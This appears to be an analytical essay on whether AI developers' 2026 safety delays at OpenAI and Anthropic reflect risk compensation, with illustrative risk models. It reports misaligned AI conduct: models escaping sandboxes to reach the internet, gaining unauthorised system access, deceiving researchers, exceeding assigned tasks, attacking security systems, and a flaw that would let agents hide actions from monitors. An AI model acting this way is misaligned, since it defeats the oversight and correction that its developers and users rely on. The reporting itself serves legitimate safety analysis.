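On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability. Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that Astra might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber risks. It added that OpenAI still intended to release the model.

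OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By then OpenAI had isolated its training systems more strictly, expanded its monitoring and trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August and now judged the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra in September but planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities at first.

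Another pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Before resuming, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research environments. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some agents escaped and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its networks and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

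OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive researchers and go beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), that the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authority or telling users what it had done. An agent with those faults is also a poor product, so OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to hold the model back.

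On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is more capable than GPT-6 Astra and is the first public OpenAI model with a High rating for its ability to speed up AI development. The company expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests because of the higher risk.

### Anthropic's delays

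Anthropic's longest reported delay involved its Mythos model. In April the company said it would not release Mythos publicly because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay sceptical of Anthropic, describes this delay as a much larger sacrifice than the company's later pauses.

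Anthropic was also creating training environments, the sets of tasks used to train models, faster than it could check them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it froze all changes to the environments for about a month in April. It found problems in more than 10% of them and put each of those back into use only after fixing it. Around the same time, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

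After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a program to detect when a model tries to escape. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed with the new monitoring, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better detector.

The latest delay is still in progress. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic is moving engineers from capability work to safety and security, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security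 by January. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The sceptical essay says that the company will hold back some of its newer models until its misuse detectors improve. This is the kind of restraint that the safety-performance tradeoff models require, because better detectors would lead directly to wider deployment.

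### How close the developers are to the ceiling

The same record also contains evidence that these companies are going nearly as fast as they can. Gangwar says OpenAI's releases came at "breakneck speed", with two more models following GPT-6 Astra in the same month. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before it listed on the stock market. Anthropic could have delayed its next model without slowing the products it was already selling.

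The company had also weakened its promise to pause development. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more dangerous. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

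This condition resembles Armstrong and colleagues' race with public information, where the leader's safety rises with its lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, the policy may seldom require a pause. The November delay suggests that Anthropic will sometimes hold back anyway, though the policy change makes this harder to count on.

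Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He also thinks only a law can make every company comply, and the White House Accord is not a law. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

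Amodei's proposals on AI building its own successors give a rough idea of how much competition matters. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable. Amodei recommends that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from competitors and investors. Part of the gap may have another cause, since Amodei calls the 14-day rule an experiment and says the company may lengthen it.

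Outsiders can't check most of this. techtrenches.dev points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. But the filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors, and the essay accepts that the company probably did move something, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk. The filing said the delay was meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Theft would be dangerous, but the weights are also a valuable asset, so Anthropic would have some reason to wait even if it cared only about profit.

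In Gan's takeoff model, if one of three equal labs finishes six weeks late, its chance of winning the commercial prize falls only from 33% to about 31%. This is just an illustration, since Gan fitted the contest's decisiveness. But small changes in timing can matter if every lab makes them. In the same model, the labs undid about a quarter of a safety gain by finishing about five weeks sooner. Developers that are holding back by only a few weeks could therefore offset a noticeable part of a safety improvement by speeding up.

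Even a developer that never holds back performance for safety could offset some kinds of safety improvement. If monitoring adds 20% to computing use, as OpenAI estimates, every 100 units of monitored work need another 20 for monitoring. If a discovery halved the computing needed for monitoring, the same 120 units would support about 109 units of monitored work. The discovery would raise the maximum performance possible, and a company already at the maximum would probably use the extra capacity.

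### Compensation or ordinary caution?

OpenAI built new safeguards and then released a more capable model. This sequence fits risk compensation, but a careful company that had always planned to release the model would also have made it safe first. The two explanations differ in what the company would have done without the safeguards.

Suppose an existing model carries a 4% risk of serious harm over the next year and a new model carries 12%. New safeguards cut either risk by three quarters. The developer adopts them and releases the new model, so the risk falls from 4% to 3%.

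| What the developer would have done without the safeguards | Risk without the safeguards | Risk if the safeguards had not changed its choice | Actual risk | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released the new model anyway | 12% | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| Kept the existing model | 4% | 1% | 3% | 0.67 |

*Calculated as an illustration.*

Measuring total risk before and after the release would show whether people had become safer. In this example they have, by one percentage point in both rows. To find the offset share, researchers would also need to know the developer's plans. A release schedule written before anyone had developed the safeguards would help. Researchers could also compare companies that adopted the same outside discovery at different times, since a company that was compensating should speed up or widen access soon after adopting it.

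Astra probably belongs in the second row, at least for the weeks of the delay, because OpenAI's own rules required stronger safeguards before it could release a Critical model. The company will sometimes cancel a release, as it did with GPT-6.1. But in most of the race models, developers respond to a safety discovery, whereas OpenAI already had a dangerous model and developed safeguards in order to release it. Its behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a safety discovery it hadn't been looking for.

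OpenAI's plans for access are a clearer sign of compensation. The company expects Astra's safeguards to block more legitimate work at launch than it ultimately wants, and plans to adjust them to interrupt users less and expand access. If its detectors get better at telling attackers from defenders, OpenAI will use some of that improvement to allow wider use. This may well be worthwhile, since the abilities that help attackers also help people find and repair security flaws.

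A cautious release policy can also result in full compensation. If a company releases each model as soon as its risk falls to a fixed limit, then like the rivals under a risk ceiling, it becomes no safer unless it tightens the limit. Both companies say they raised their standards in 2026. If they did, the risk should fall from one model to the next, other things being equal.

The published measurements can't confirm that AI developers are holding back performance for safety. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, nearly a fivefold drop. If each successful request did about five times as much damage with Astra, the more capable model, the expected harm would be unchanged. Nobody knows how much more damage each one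 actually does, and OpenAI has other safeguards that these figures leave out.

OpenAI also tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Such tests can miss serious problems. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment as severe as its own incidents revealed. METR and Redwood Research, which studies ways to control AI systems, found a weakness at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported in October that the two groups had not verified this.

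It also matters whom a company is trying to satisfy. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. The developer in the race models is similar. The description fails when the developer is responding to pressure from governments, staff or the public, who may have different ideas about what is safe. If the pauses of 2026 were partly a response to such pressure, they could end once people felt reassured, even if the systems were no safer.

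### The conjecture about human feedback

Trammell suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback made some companies willing to release more capable models. This is still a conjecture, which he gave as an example of how compensation might work and did not measure. Companies have released more capable models since they adopted the method, but they also found other ways to improve their models over the same period.

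Human feedback also makes a chatbot more useful, so a company would have had a commercial reason to release the improved version even if it were no safer. To test the conjecture, researchers would need records of models that a company held back as too dangerous and then released once human feedback had improved their behaviour.

The Astra launch is better documented, because OpenAI listed training the model to refuse harmful requests among the safeguards behind its decision to release it. But the company introduced that training together with better monitoring and limits on access, so even here nobody can tell how much the training contributed to the decision.
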